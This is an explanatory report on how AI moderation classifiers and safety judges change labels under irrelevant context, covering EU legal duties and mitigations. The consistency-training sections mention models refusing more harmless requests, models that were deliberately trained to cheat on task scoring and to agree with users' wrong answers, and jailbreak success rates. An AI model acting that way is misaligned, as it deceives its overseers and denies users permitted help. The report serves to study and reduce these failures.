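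For some items 69% is too high, because p varies between items. If a model has learned the wrong meaning of a slang word, it may be right only 5% of the time on posts that use it. Two attempts will then agree about 90% of the time, nearly always on the wrong label. The confident errors that Casanova and colleagues reported, which fuller prompts rarely corrected, are probably of this kind.

When Yue and Vance reran Haiku on about 60,000 comments, only 2.4% of its labels changed. But Haiku flagged 18.8% of the comments that most raters considered harmless and missed 35% of those they considered toxic. Since few comments were toxic, about 20% of its labels overall differed from the majority's. Rerunning the model would have revealed only a small part of that disagreement.

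Inconsistency is stronger evidence of error than consistency is of accuracy. If a model labels the same post "safe" once and "unsafe" once under the same policy, and nothing relevant has changed, one of the labels must be wrong. If it answers "safe" both times, both labels could still be wrong.

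## What does unstable labelling mean for trust in moderation and safety labels?

When labels are unstable, a platform may remove one person's post but keep the same post from someone else. A company may let through more harmful material than it expected from its tests, and a researcher may publish a trend caused by the classifier rather than by changes in the posts. EU law lets users challenge moderation decisions, but neither of the two main laws requires companies to test whether context changes their labels.

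### Two identical posts

Suppose two people post the same sentence, and a classifier labels only one of the posts toxic because the software retrieved different text as context for each. Neither person can see that text. The person whose post disappears can't tell whether the post broke a rule, and an appeal that just reruns the model may succeed only because the retrieved text has changed.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, argued that decisions like this are unfair even when the classifier is accurate on average. They applied Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's definition of algorithmic arbitrariness to toxicity labels. Their experiment varied the classifier's training, not the context. They trained one toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting point for training. They kept the 35 versions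 whose performance was not significantly different from the original's, along with 18 of 20 versions of a second classifier.

At least two versions of the first classifier gave conflicting labels to 34.2% of sentences, compared with 23.9% for the second classifier. The researchers compare this to a judge who flips a coin. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict speech only where the law provides for it and the restriction is necessary. The covenant doesn't bind companies directly, but the researchers take from it the principle that moderation must follow rules. They argue that a random decision breaks this principle even if it is correct.

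The coin comparison overstates how random the labels were. The 34.2% includes sentences on which only one of the 35 versions disagreed, and it would grow if the researchers trained more versions. The figure to compare with a flip rate is 8.4%, the share of sentences on which two random versions disagreed. If the labels on the disputed sentences had been set by fair coin tosses, two versions would have disagreed on about 17% of all sentences. The researchers calculated that the typical split on a disputed sentence was 86% to 14%.

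The finding that versions disagree more about some social groups than others is harder to dismiss. In one comparison, versions gave conflicting labels to 38% of sentences about race but only 20% of sentences with misogyny or misandry. The gaps between groups seem smaller for the classifier whose training data covered the groups evenly, so uneven data may be part of the cause.

The fairness argument is stronger for context than for random seeds. Once a company has chosen a version of a classifier, every user gets that version, so the choice of seed doesn't cause identical posts to get different labels. A classifier that reacts to irrelevant context can label identical posts differently. The effect of context is also easier to detect. A company can find it by running one model twice on the same post in different contexts, whereas Gomez and colleagues point out that the effect of a seed shows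 up only when someone compares several models.

### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

People who use several sites also face several classifiers. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some" with the name of one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, often followed by a call to exclude or harm the group. The other sentences were neutral or positive.

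On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's moderation service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. For sentences about Christians, the averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. Scores varied less for sentences about sexual orientation, race and gender than for those about education, class and personal interests.

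These scores measure different things. The two moderation services report a confidence, the general models rated each sentence on a scale given in the prompt, and Perspective gives a toxicity score. A gap of 0.5 between two systems might shrink or disappear if each operator chose a suitable threshold.

The test sentences ranged from insults to calls for violence, so a good system's scores ought to vary. Fasching and Lelkes, however, also treat the wide spread of OpenAI's scores as a sign of inconsistent decisions and the narrow spread of Mistral's as a sign of consistency. The middle half of the scores from Mistral's service lay within 0.014 of each other, which may mean only that the service hardly distinguishes between the sentences.

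Some of the disagreement is about policy. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence that called the group "great people", while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. A site could reasonably choose either rule, and sites can differ as long as users know which rule each one uses.

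A site's moderation is harder to defend when its labels change because it has replaced one model with another, while its written rules stay the same. Sites that use Perspective may soon face this problem, since Yue and Vance report that it will shut down at the end of 2026.

### A platform with 10 million items a day

A small shift in labels can let through many more harmful items on a large platform. A hypothetical platform checks 10 million items a day, of which 1% are harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones. If added context makes the classifier miss 8% of the harmful items it would have caught, the number it misses each day rises by 72%, from 10,000 to 17,200.

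The operator might not notice. Suppose the classifier also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless items, and the context removes 8% of these false alarms too.

| Items per day | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, caught | 90,000 | 82,800 |
| Harmful, missed | 10,000 | 17,200 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 198,000 | 182,160 |
| Total errors | 208,000 | 199,360 |

Accuracy rises from 97.9% to 98.0%, and human reviewers have 8% fewer flags to check. Both changes look like improvements. The problem would show up only in a separate count of missed harmful items, which takes a lot of work because someone has to search for harm among the items the classifier passed.

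Context can also help the classifier catch items it had missed. If it caught a tenth of those 10,000, the net loss would be 6,200 items a day. The 8% is plausible because it is close to the average loss that Wikipedia passages caused in guard models.

### Trends that the labels create

Much of what researchers believe about toxic conversations comes from automatic labels, including the belief that these conversations get worse as a thread goes on. Yue and Vance tested what happens to this finding when a language model does the labelling. The share of news comments labelled toxic fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply when crowd raters did the labelling, but rose by 0.93 points per level when Claude Haiku 5.5 did. Haiku's increase amounts to nearly 5 points over five levels, in a collection where the raters called only 7.6% of comments toxic.

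Most of the false rise came from Haiku's tendency to treat "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments the raters considered harmless, 23% of those that start a thread address someone as "you", compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. When the researchers rewrote "you" in the third person throughout a 5% sample, the gap between Haiku's trend and the raters' shrank by two thirds.

Errors unrelated to a comment's position could not have had this effect. With such errors,

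measured slope = (TPR − FPR) × true slope,

where TPR is the share of toxic comments that the model flags and FPR is the share of harmless ones. Haiku's rates were about 65% and 19%, so errors of this kind would have weakened the slope from −0.12 to about −0.06. They would not have reversed it.

Errors that vary with position can create a trend where none exists. In an example from the paper, 10% of comments are toxic at every level of a thread, and a model finds 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at the top level and one percentage point more at each level below. As a result, it flags 12.5% of all comments at the top and 17.9% six levels down, although the conversation is no more toxic there.

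Adding context made the problem worse. When Haiku saw the comment each reply was answering, the gap between its trend and the human raters' grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level of reply. Raters who saw the earlier comment still reported a slight fall. Researchers who add context to improve labels could therefore end up with a worse finding. Platforms that use AI labels to estimate how much harmful content they carry, as Meta has begun to do, could make the same mistake.

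The usual checks don't detect this. Relabelling the sample in a later batch changed Haiku's trend by only 0.02 points per level, so the second run produced nearly the same wrong trend. High agreement with human labels doesn't rule out the problem either. The researchers prove that labels with a kappa of 0.9 against the human labels could still show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. In one test, putting eight labelled examples in the prompt raised Haiku's kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but also increased the false rise.

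The effect on trends varied between datasets. In hate speech datasets from Reddit and Gab, Haiku's labels showed a falling trend, as the human labels did, but it was about half as steep. A pattern found with one model on one site may therefore be real, exaggerated or false, and researchers need some human labels from different parts of the conversations to find out which. A thousand such labels, collected with a sampling method that Yue and Vance designed, were enough to rule out the rise in Haiku's labels.

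### Reported safety scores

Safety evaluations often report the share of a chatbot's replies that a judge model calls harmful. If the true share is p, the reported share is

r = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Suppose two chatbots each give harmful replies 10% of the time. The judge sees the first chatbot's replies alone and catches 90% of the harmful ones. It sees the second's replies together with the documents that chatbot retrieved, and catches 80%. In both cases it wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. The first chatbot's reported rate is 10.8% and the second's is 9.8%, so the second looks safer although the two are equally harmful. Rerunning the judge on the same inputs wouldn't fix this, because the difference would recur.

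Unstable labels can also mislead when harm is rare, even if the judge is equally likely to flip either label. If 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful and the judge mislabels 2% of all replies at random, the reported rate is nearly 3%, and most of the replies it flags are harmless. A chatbot with twice as many harmful replies would have a reported rate of 3.9%, which is only about a third higher.

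Judges can do far worse than this on unfamiliar material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels and reports that their accuracy often fell close to chance when the chatbots, prompts and topics differed from those used to validate the judges. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the easy cases, so these judges would do better on a chatbot's ordinary replies. The paper measures accuracy, not flips, but the same formula applies to both. Whenever a judge's error rates depend on what it is judging, part of the difference between two safety scores may come from changes in those error rates.

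### Human moderators are inconsistent too

The best reply to these concerns is that people also change their minds. If a model replaces less consistent moderators, users are better off even though the model isn't perfect. To test this fairly, researchers would ask the same person to label the same item twice in the same context, with enough time in between to forget the first answer. They would then compare the share of changed labels with the model's noise floor. Disagreement between two moderators should instead be compared with disagreement between two models.

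One group labelled the same tweets twice, three months apart. As a rough estimate, about 5.4% of the labels changed without a good reason in the conversation. About 1% to 7% of models' labels changed between identical runs at temperature zero, so there is no sign here that people are steadier than models when nothing relevant has changed.

But we can learn little from this about the effect of irrelevant text. Most moderators would presumably ignore an encyclopaedia paragraph next to a threat, but adding such paragraphs changed up to 24% of a guard model's labels. The test didn't include people, so the size of the difference between moderators and the model is unknown.

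Haiku's errors also differ in kind from those of human raters. Yue and Vance checked single crowd raters against the majority of the other raters. The single raters made many errors, but their false alarm rate rose by only 0.01 points per level of reply, compared with 1.02 for Haiku. Using one rater's labels weakened the real trend from −0.12 to −0.08, as random errors would, whereas Haiku's errors replaced it with a false trend.

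Gomez and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their retrained classifiers disagreed most on sentences that also divided human annotators, as one would expect if those sentences were simply hard. But the classifiers also disagreed on many sentences that every annotator had labelled the same way.

A user who appeals to a second human moderator reaches someone with different blind spots. If a company uses the same model for the decision and the appeal, the appeal won't correct mistakes that the model makes consistently.

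### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, applies to online intermediaries such as social networks and hosting companies. These services are responsible for meeting its duties, whatever kind of classifier they use. Most of these duties have applied since 17 February 2024.

The European Commission explains that providers must publish a report on their moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. The exact wording, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, is "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Micro and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

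Davy objects in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that these required indicators don't include precision, the share of flags that are correct, or recall, the share of harmful items that the system catches. On the invented platform with 10 million items a day, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, even though it would miss every harmful item. A single error rate can also stay the same when labels flip, if as many become wrong as become right.

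Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting company that removes or restricts a post must tell the user why. *Automated Transparency* (2024) notes that the explanation must be "clear and specific". It must give the facts behind the decision and say whether the company used automated means. A user could argue that the facts include any text that the software added, but the DSA doesn't mention this.

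The DSA requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and platforms may not settle complaints by automated means alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. The complaint process is the DSA's most useful protection against an unstable label, because a person looks at the post again. But it helps only users who complain, and it does nothing about harmful posts that a classifier wrongly passed.

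Platforms also send an anonymised record of each decision to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million of these records from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025, along with the first reports to follow the EU's new standard format. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Half of X's records arrived about a month or more after the decision.

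Even perfect records wouldn't show whether a platform treats similar cases the same way. The records describe each decision but don't let outsiders link it to a particular post, so they can't use the records to find identical posts with different outcomes.

Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks that their services create, including through their moderation systems. The DSA lists testing algorithms as one way to reduce those risks. A regulator could ask for a test of label stability on this basis, but the DSA doesn't explicitly require one.

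### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers consistency in more detail, but it applies to fewer moderation systems. The main rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Their instructions must state how accurate they are. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems.

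A company could meet Article 15's requirement for consistent performance with labels that change often. A classifier that is 88% accurate every month has consistent accuracy, even if it gets different items wrong each time. The resilience requirement applies more directly to unstable labels, since a retrieved document that changes a label for no good reason is arguably an inconsistency in the system's environment. But Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test, and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness.

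These rules are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The rules generally won't apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

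Even then, Article 15 won't cover most moderation. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, and Annex III doesn't list content moderation. According to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, Annex III does include systems that classify emergency calls or decide which emergency patients to treat first. A crisis detector could be covered if an emergency service used it to set priorities, but probably not if it only displayed a helpline number. A mental-health chatbot that counts as a medical device might come under Annex I.

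A new ban in the AI Act has affected some safety classifiers since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble to the July amendment lists content classification as one possible safeguard, and safeguards are expected to prevent such output or reduce it sufficiently. If adding an irrelevant sentence to a request reliably changed a classifier's label from "unsafe" to "safe", the provider would struggle to show that the safeguard was adequate.

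## What reduces unwanted changes of label?

Keeping irrelevant text out of the model's input is the surest way to stop it from changing a label. When the text has to be included, a more detailed policy, voting, training and human review can each help, but all of them leave some errors, and voting and training can make a wrong label more stable.

### Giving the model less text

A classifier often receives text it doesn't need, only because the software already had it. An operator can avoid the flips that She and colleagues found in the labels of requests by screening the user's message before retrieval adds passages to it. The passages may still need checking, since an attacker could have planted instructions in one, but a separate call to the model can do that.

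Added text can be removed if the policy could never require a different label because of it. A paragraph on the history of locks meets this test, but a reply such as "Yes, the second one" can't be judged without the request, so the request has to stay.

Labelling each item in a fresh session removes the influence of earlier answers. When operators must send many items through one conversation, Temkit suggests mixing items likely to get a "yes" with those likely to get a "no", but warns that some drift will remain. Mixing is a weak substitute for fresh sessions, because histories split evenly between "yes" and "no" shifted the answers nearly as far as mostly "no" histories did. It also requires guessing the labels in advance. If the earlier answers were useful as examples, the operator can put a few fixed examples in the policy so every item gets the same ones.

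Marking which text to judge is worth doing, but it doesn't always work. For example, telling guard models to ignore retrieved passages made their labels for replies more stable, but not always their labels for requests.

### Writing a more detailed policy

If a policy doesn't settle a borderline case, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), both at Cisco, tested whether much longer definitions help. They wrote definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with required elements, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment definition is more than 300 lines long.

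Six models labelled 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations per category, once with a paragraph-long definition and once with the detailed one. The researchers weighted the results to represent ordinary traffic. The table shows how often five of the models disagreed with the sixth, Claude Opus 4.6, about whether a conversation showed an intent to harass.

| Model | Disagreements per 1,000, short definition | Disagreements per 1,000, detailed definition |
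|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 |

The 57-fold reduction for GPT-5.4 Mini is the largest in the study. Labels for hate speech improved less, because the models already agreed on them when given a short definition.

Part of the reduction may occur because models flag fewer conversations under the detailed definitions, which exclude, for instance, hostility towards the AI and fiction without a real target. Two models that each flag one conversation in 1,000 can disagree on at most two in 1,000, even if they never flag the same one.

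These figures also measure agreement between models, not a model's consistency with itself, since each model labelled each conversation only once per definition. If the runs are independent, the average of two models' noise floors can't exceed their rate of disagreement, although one model's noise floor may be up to twice that rate. Berlin and Swanda's argument that noise between runs can't exceed the disagreement between models is therefore nearly right. But disagreement between models doesn't limit the effect of added context. A retrieved paragraph could change the labels of all six models in the same direction, and they would still agree perfectly.

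For *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Santos (2026) had one model, Llama 3 8B, label 3,728 test sentences as hateful or not. Adding a definition made the labels slightly less stable. Two runs would disagree on 4.2% of sentences without a definition, 4.8% with Reddit's rule and 6.6% with a definition from Bulgarian law.

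Santos simulated the repeated runs by drawing labels from the model's probabilities. That should come close to real reruns, since each answer was a single token. The probabilities also depended heavily on the set-up, which is a bigger concern. When the model processed sentences one at a time instead of in batches of 32, one of the two labels had a probability of practically zero for 94% of the sentences, which would leave very little noise to measure. The thesis shows that a definition doesn't necessarily make a small model's labels more stable, but its results don't establish what happens with larger models.

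The two studies are compatible, since the smallest commercial model in the Cisco study, GPT-5.4 Nano, also had trouble with the detailed rules. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus didn't, often because Nano reacted to harmful keywords and missed the exceptions that followed. Neither study added irrelevant text around the item, so we don't know whether a detailed policy keeps such text from changing the label. Another change to the policy's wording, renaming "safe" and "unsafe" as 1 and 2, made judge models follow new policies more readily but sometimes less accurately.

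### Taking a vote

An operator can also run the model several times on the same input and use the most common label. If each run gives the right label with probability p, and the runs are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
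| 20% | 10% | 6% |

Voting makes the more likely label even more likely, whether or not it is right. If the model is right 90% of the time without context, three votes raise this to 97%. If a retrieved paragraph has reduced the model's accuracy to 20%, three votes lower it to 10%, and five lower it further.

Voting can therefore raise or lower the flip rate, because it reduces noise but makes a large shift in the model's label probabilities show up more reliably. Suppose context moves the probability of the right label from 90% to 70%. Single runs with and without the context would disagree 34% of the time, and majority votes of three runs would disagree 23% of the time. If context moves the probability from 90% to 20%, single runs would disagree 74% of the time and majority votes 87%.

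Voting over three runs takes three times as much compute as a single run, and at temperature zero the runs are usually identical, so voting rarely changes the label. For a classifier that answers with one token, reading the probability of each label from a single run gives the same information as a very large number of votes. Voting makes more sense for models that write out their reasoning first, because the reasoning can differ between runs.

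Varying the context between votes, for instance by retrieving different passages each time, may not prevent unwanted changes of label, because different contexts can push the label in the same direction. Wikipedia passages mostly pushed guard models towards "safe", and the changes in exam answers that Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured remained after averaging over ten different nonsense texts.

Reasoning before answering is another way to spend extra computing, but it steadied exam answers far more than it steadied guard models' labels.

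### Training a model to ignore irrelevant text

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to an item with irrelevant text added as it would respond to the item alone. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares two versions. Both use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with added text. The added text is either a misleading cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, or a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a chatbot to answer a harmful request. The first version records the model's answer to the plain prompt and trains the model to give that answer to both prompts. The second trains the model to have matching internal states on the text that the two prompts share.

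For Gemini 2.5 Flash, training that matches answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. The model answered 75.5% of such requests after this training, compared with 88.3% after training that matches internal states. However, an average of 38.1% of jailbreaks still succeeded after matching internal states, compared with 5.7% after matching answers.

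These results are for a chatbot's answers, but Pinneri and Louizos applied the same idea to guard models, using rewordings of a reply instead of added context. The guard model scores a set of rewordings, the researchers choose one target score for the set, and training moves all the scores towards that target.

Using the average score as the target made labels very stable, but partly by pushing everything towards "safe", and accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a lower target when a few rewordings scored as much safer than the rest. With this target, average flip rates fell by 45% to 81%, and accuracy rose by one to three points for five of the six models. The gains didn't fully carry over to styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips became more common for three of the six models on replies they had first scored as confidently safe.

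One of their examples shows how a model can become more consistent by getting more labels wrong. Before training, Llama Guard 3 gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so both sentences counted as unsafe, although the second looks harmless. In another example, training corrected the labels. The model had called two wordings of a sexist remark about women and computer science safe, and after training it called both unsafe.

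#### What a trained model stops noticing

A model can satisfy the training objective by ignoring the added text, even when that text is useful. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this with four training methods on two small models. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but correct hints lost about as much influence. Rewriting the training answers to take account of whether the hint was right didn't solve this, and mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds of hint.

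The hints contained no evidence, and only about 20% of those in training were correct, which is no better than guessing among four options, so it was sensible for a model to learn to ignore them. An explanation of a slang word does give a reason to change the label, and the study doesn't show that models trained this way would ignore that too. There is still some reason to worry, because Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting good arguments.

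The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method that matches internal states removed 82% of the influence of wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% of the influence of equally strong hints placed after them. Putting the training hints in several positions extended the protection to the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the protection at the start. An operator who trains a guard model with retrieved passages before the message can't assume that the training will also protect against passages after it.

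#### Errors that training makes permanent

Consistency training uses the model's own answer as the target, so it can't correct a wrong answer and instead trains the model to repeat it in other contexts. If a guard model fails to recognize a new slur and labels a message "safe", training will teach it to answer "safe" even when the prompt explains the slur. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by using only harmful requests that the model already refused in their plain form.

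In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute trained open models to misbehave in known ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One kind, matching internal states, reduced cheating on how tasks are scored by 55 percentage points but increased agreement with users' wrong answers in arithmetic by 19 points. The researchers suggest that the training reduced the cheating because it was fragile and varied, but reinforced agreement with the user because that was already a stable habit. In a separate comparison of Llama models, the increase in agreement almost disappeared when the model had already been trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani recommend testing for safety both before and after consistency training.

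The results also depend on what the training makes consistent. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a Gemma model from producing distressed-sounding replies after a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Training for consistent answers nearly eliminated these replies, but three methods that trained for consistent internal states made them more common.

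A more promising design includes cases where the added text is right. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes training a model with 4 billion parameters on cues that supported the correct answer as often as a wrong one. With two labels, such a cue carries no information about which is correct, so following it brings no benefit. The model resisted misleading cues better and still performed as well when the cue was right. Unlike ordinary consistency training, this method needs correct answers. *FairJudge* (2026) has the related aim of keeping a judge model's judgement stable when only the order, length or formatting of answers changes, while letting it change with the grading criteria.

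### Sending disagreements to people

An operator who can't prevent flips can detect them by labeling each item with and without the context. The system accepts the label if the two match and otherwise sends the item to a human reviewer. Unlike a rule that sends only low-confidence labels to reviewers, this also catches items whose label changes despite a wide margin.

Reviewing every item whose label flips takes a lot of work. With a flip rate of 8%, a million items produce 80,000 reviews, or more than 1,300 hours at one minute each. Detecting the flips also doubles the number of model runs. If 1% of the items are harmful and flips are equally common among harmful and harmless items, only 800 of the 80,000 reviews concern harmful items. Some of the reviews are also due to noise. If labels differ between identical runs 3% of the time, about 30,000 items would go to reviewers even if the context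 had no effect.

Operators can reduce the time spent on review by deciding which kinds of mistake justify it. Where a false alarm does little harm, as with a banner showing a helpline number, the system can act if either label indicates a risk, without anyone reviewing the disagreement. Where wrongly removing a post would do serious harm, reviewers can concentrate on posts that the model labels for removal only when it sees the context.

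A person can also correct the policy instead of individual labels. Berlin and Swanda look for items on which different models disagree and trace each disagreement to a gap or contradiction in the definition. A model drafts a correction, and a person decides whether to accept it. A series of these edits raised F1 for harassment from 0.47 to 0.65. One decision about the policy can apply to many later items, so it uses a reviewer's time better than repeating the same decision for each post. The researchers found that most of the remaining disagreements were genuinely ambiguous, so policy edits won't resolve all of them.

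Reviewing disagreements can't find errors that are the same with and without context. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, 60 labels became wrong with context, 40 became right and 80 were wrong either way. Reviewers who always decided correctly would raise accuracy with context from 86% to 92%, but would never see the other 80 errors. To estimate how many such errors there are, the operator also has to give reviewers a random sample of items on which the two labels agreed.

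### A check before release

A new model, prompt or retrieval source can change labels in ways that average accuracy doesn't reveal, so an operator should test each one on a fixed set of items with known correct labels. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for judge models, separates changes to the input that should alter a verdict from changes that shouldn't. A release check for a classifier can likewise separate changes to the context that should alter a label from those that shouldn't.

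| Test | What the model receives | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The same item several times | The same label |
| Irrelevant context | Unrelated passages, and passages on the same topic that don't affect the label | The same label |
| Relevant context | An explanation or earlier message that changes what the item means | The new correct label |
| New policy | The same item under different rules | The label that the new rules require |

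The tests with relevant context and a new policy are there to catch a model that has become stable by ignoring its input.

Identical runs may not be enough for the noise test, because a model that gives the same label on every identical run can still change it after any small edit. *Jagged Judges* (2026) also adds a different string of 64 random characters to the judge's instructions on each of ten runs. If a retrieved passage changes no more labels than a random string does, the passage's content probably isn't causing the changes.

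The irrelevant passages should match those in real use in length and position, since short passages and other positions can affect different items. The items should cover a broad range, not just those that the previous model got wrong, because each model has its own fragile items.

The operator should set a separate limit on negative flips for each category, so that gains in one category don't offset losses in another. With 2,000 items, an overall limit of 2% would allow 40 negative flips, even if all 40 were among the 50 messages about suicide. The rate for each category should be the share of initially correct labels that irrelevant context turns wrong.

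Testing a limit also requires enough items. Suppose the operator wants to be confident that a model loses fewer than 2% of its correct labels in a category. With 500 items that the model first labels correctly, the model should pass only if it loses four or fewer of those labels. A model with a true loss rate of 2% would do that well by chance about 3% of the time. With only 50 items, even losing none would be inconclusive, because a model with a true loss rate of 2% would lose none about 36% of the time.

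The check should be repeated whenever the collection of documents changes substantially, even if the model and prompt stay the same, because new documents change the context for the same items.
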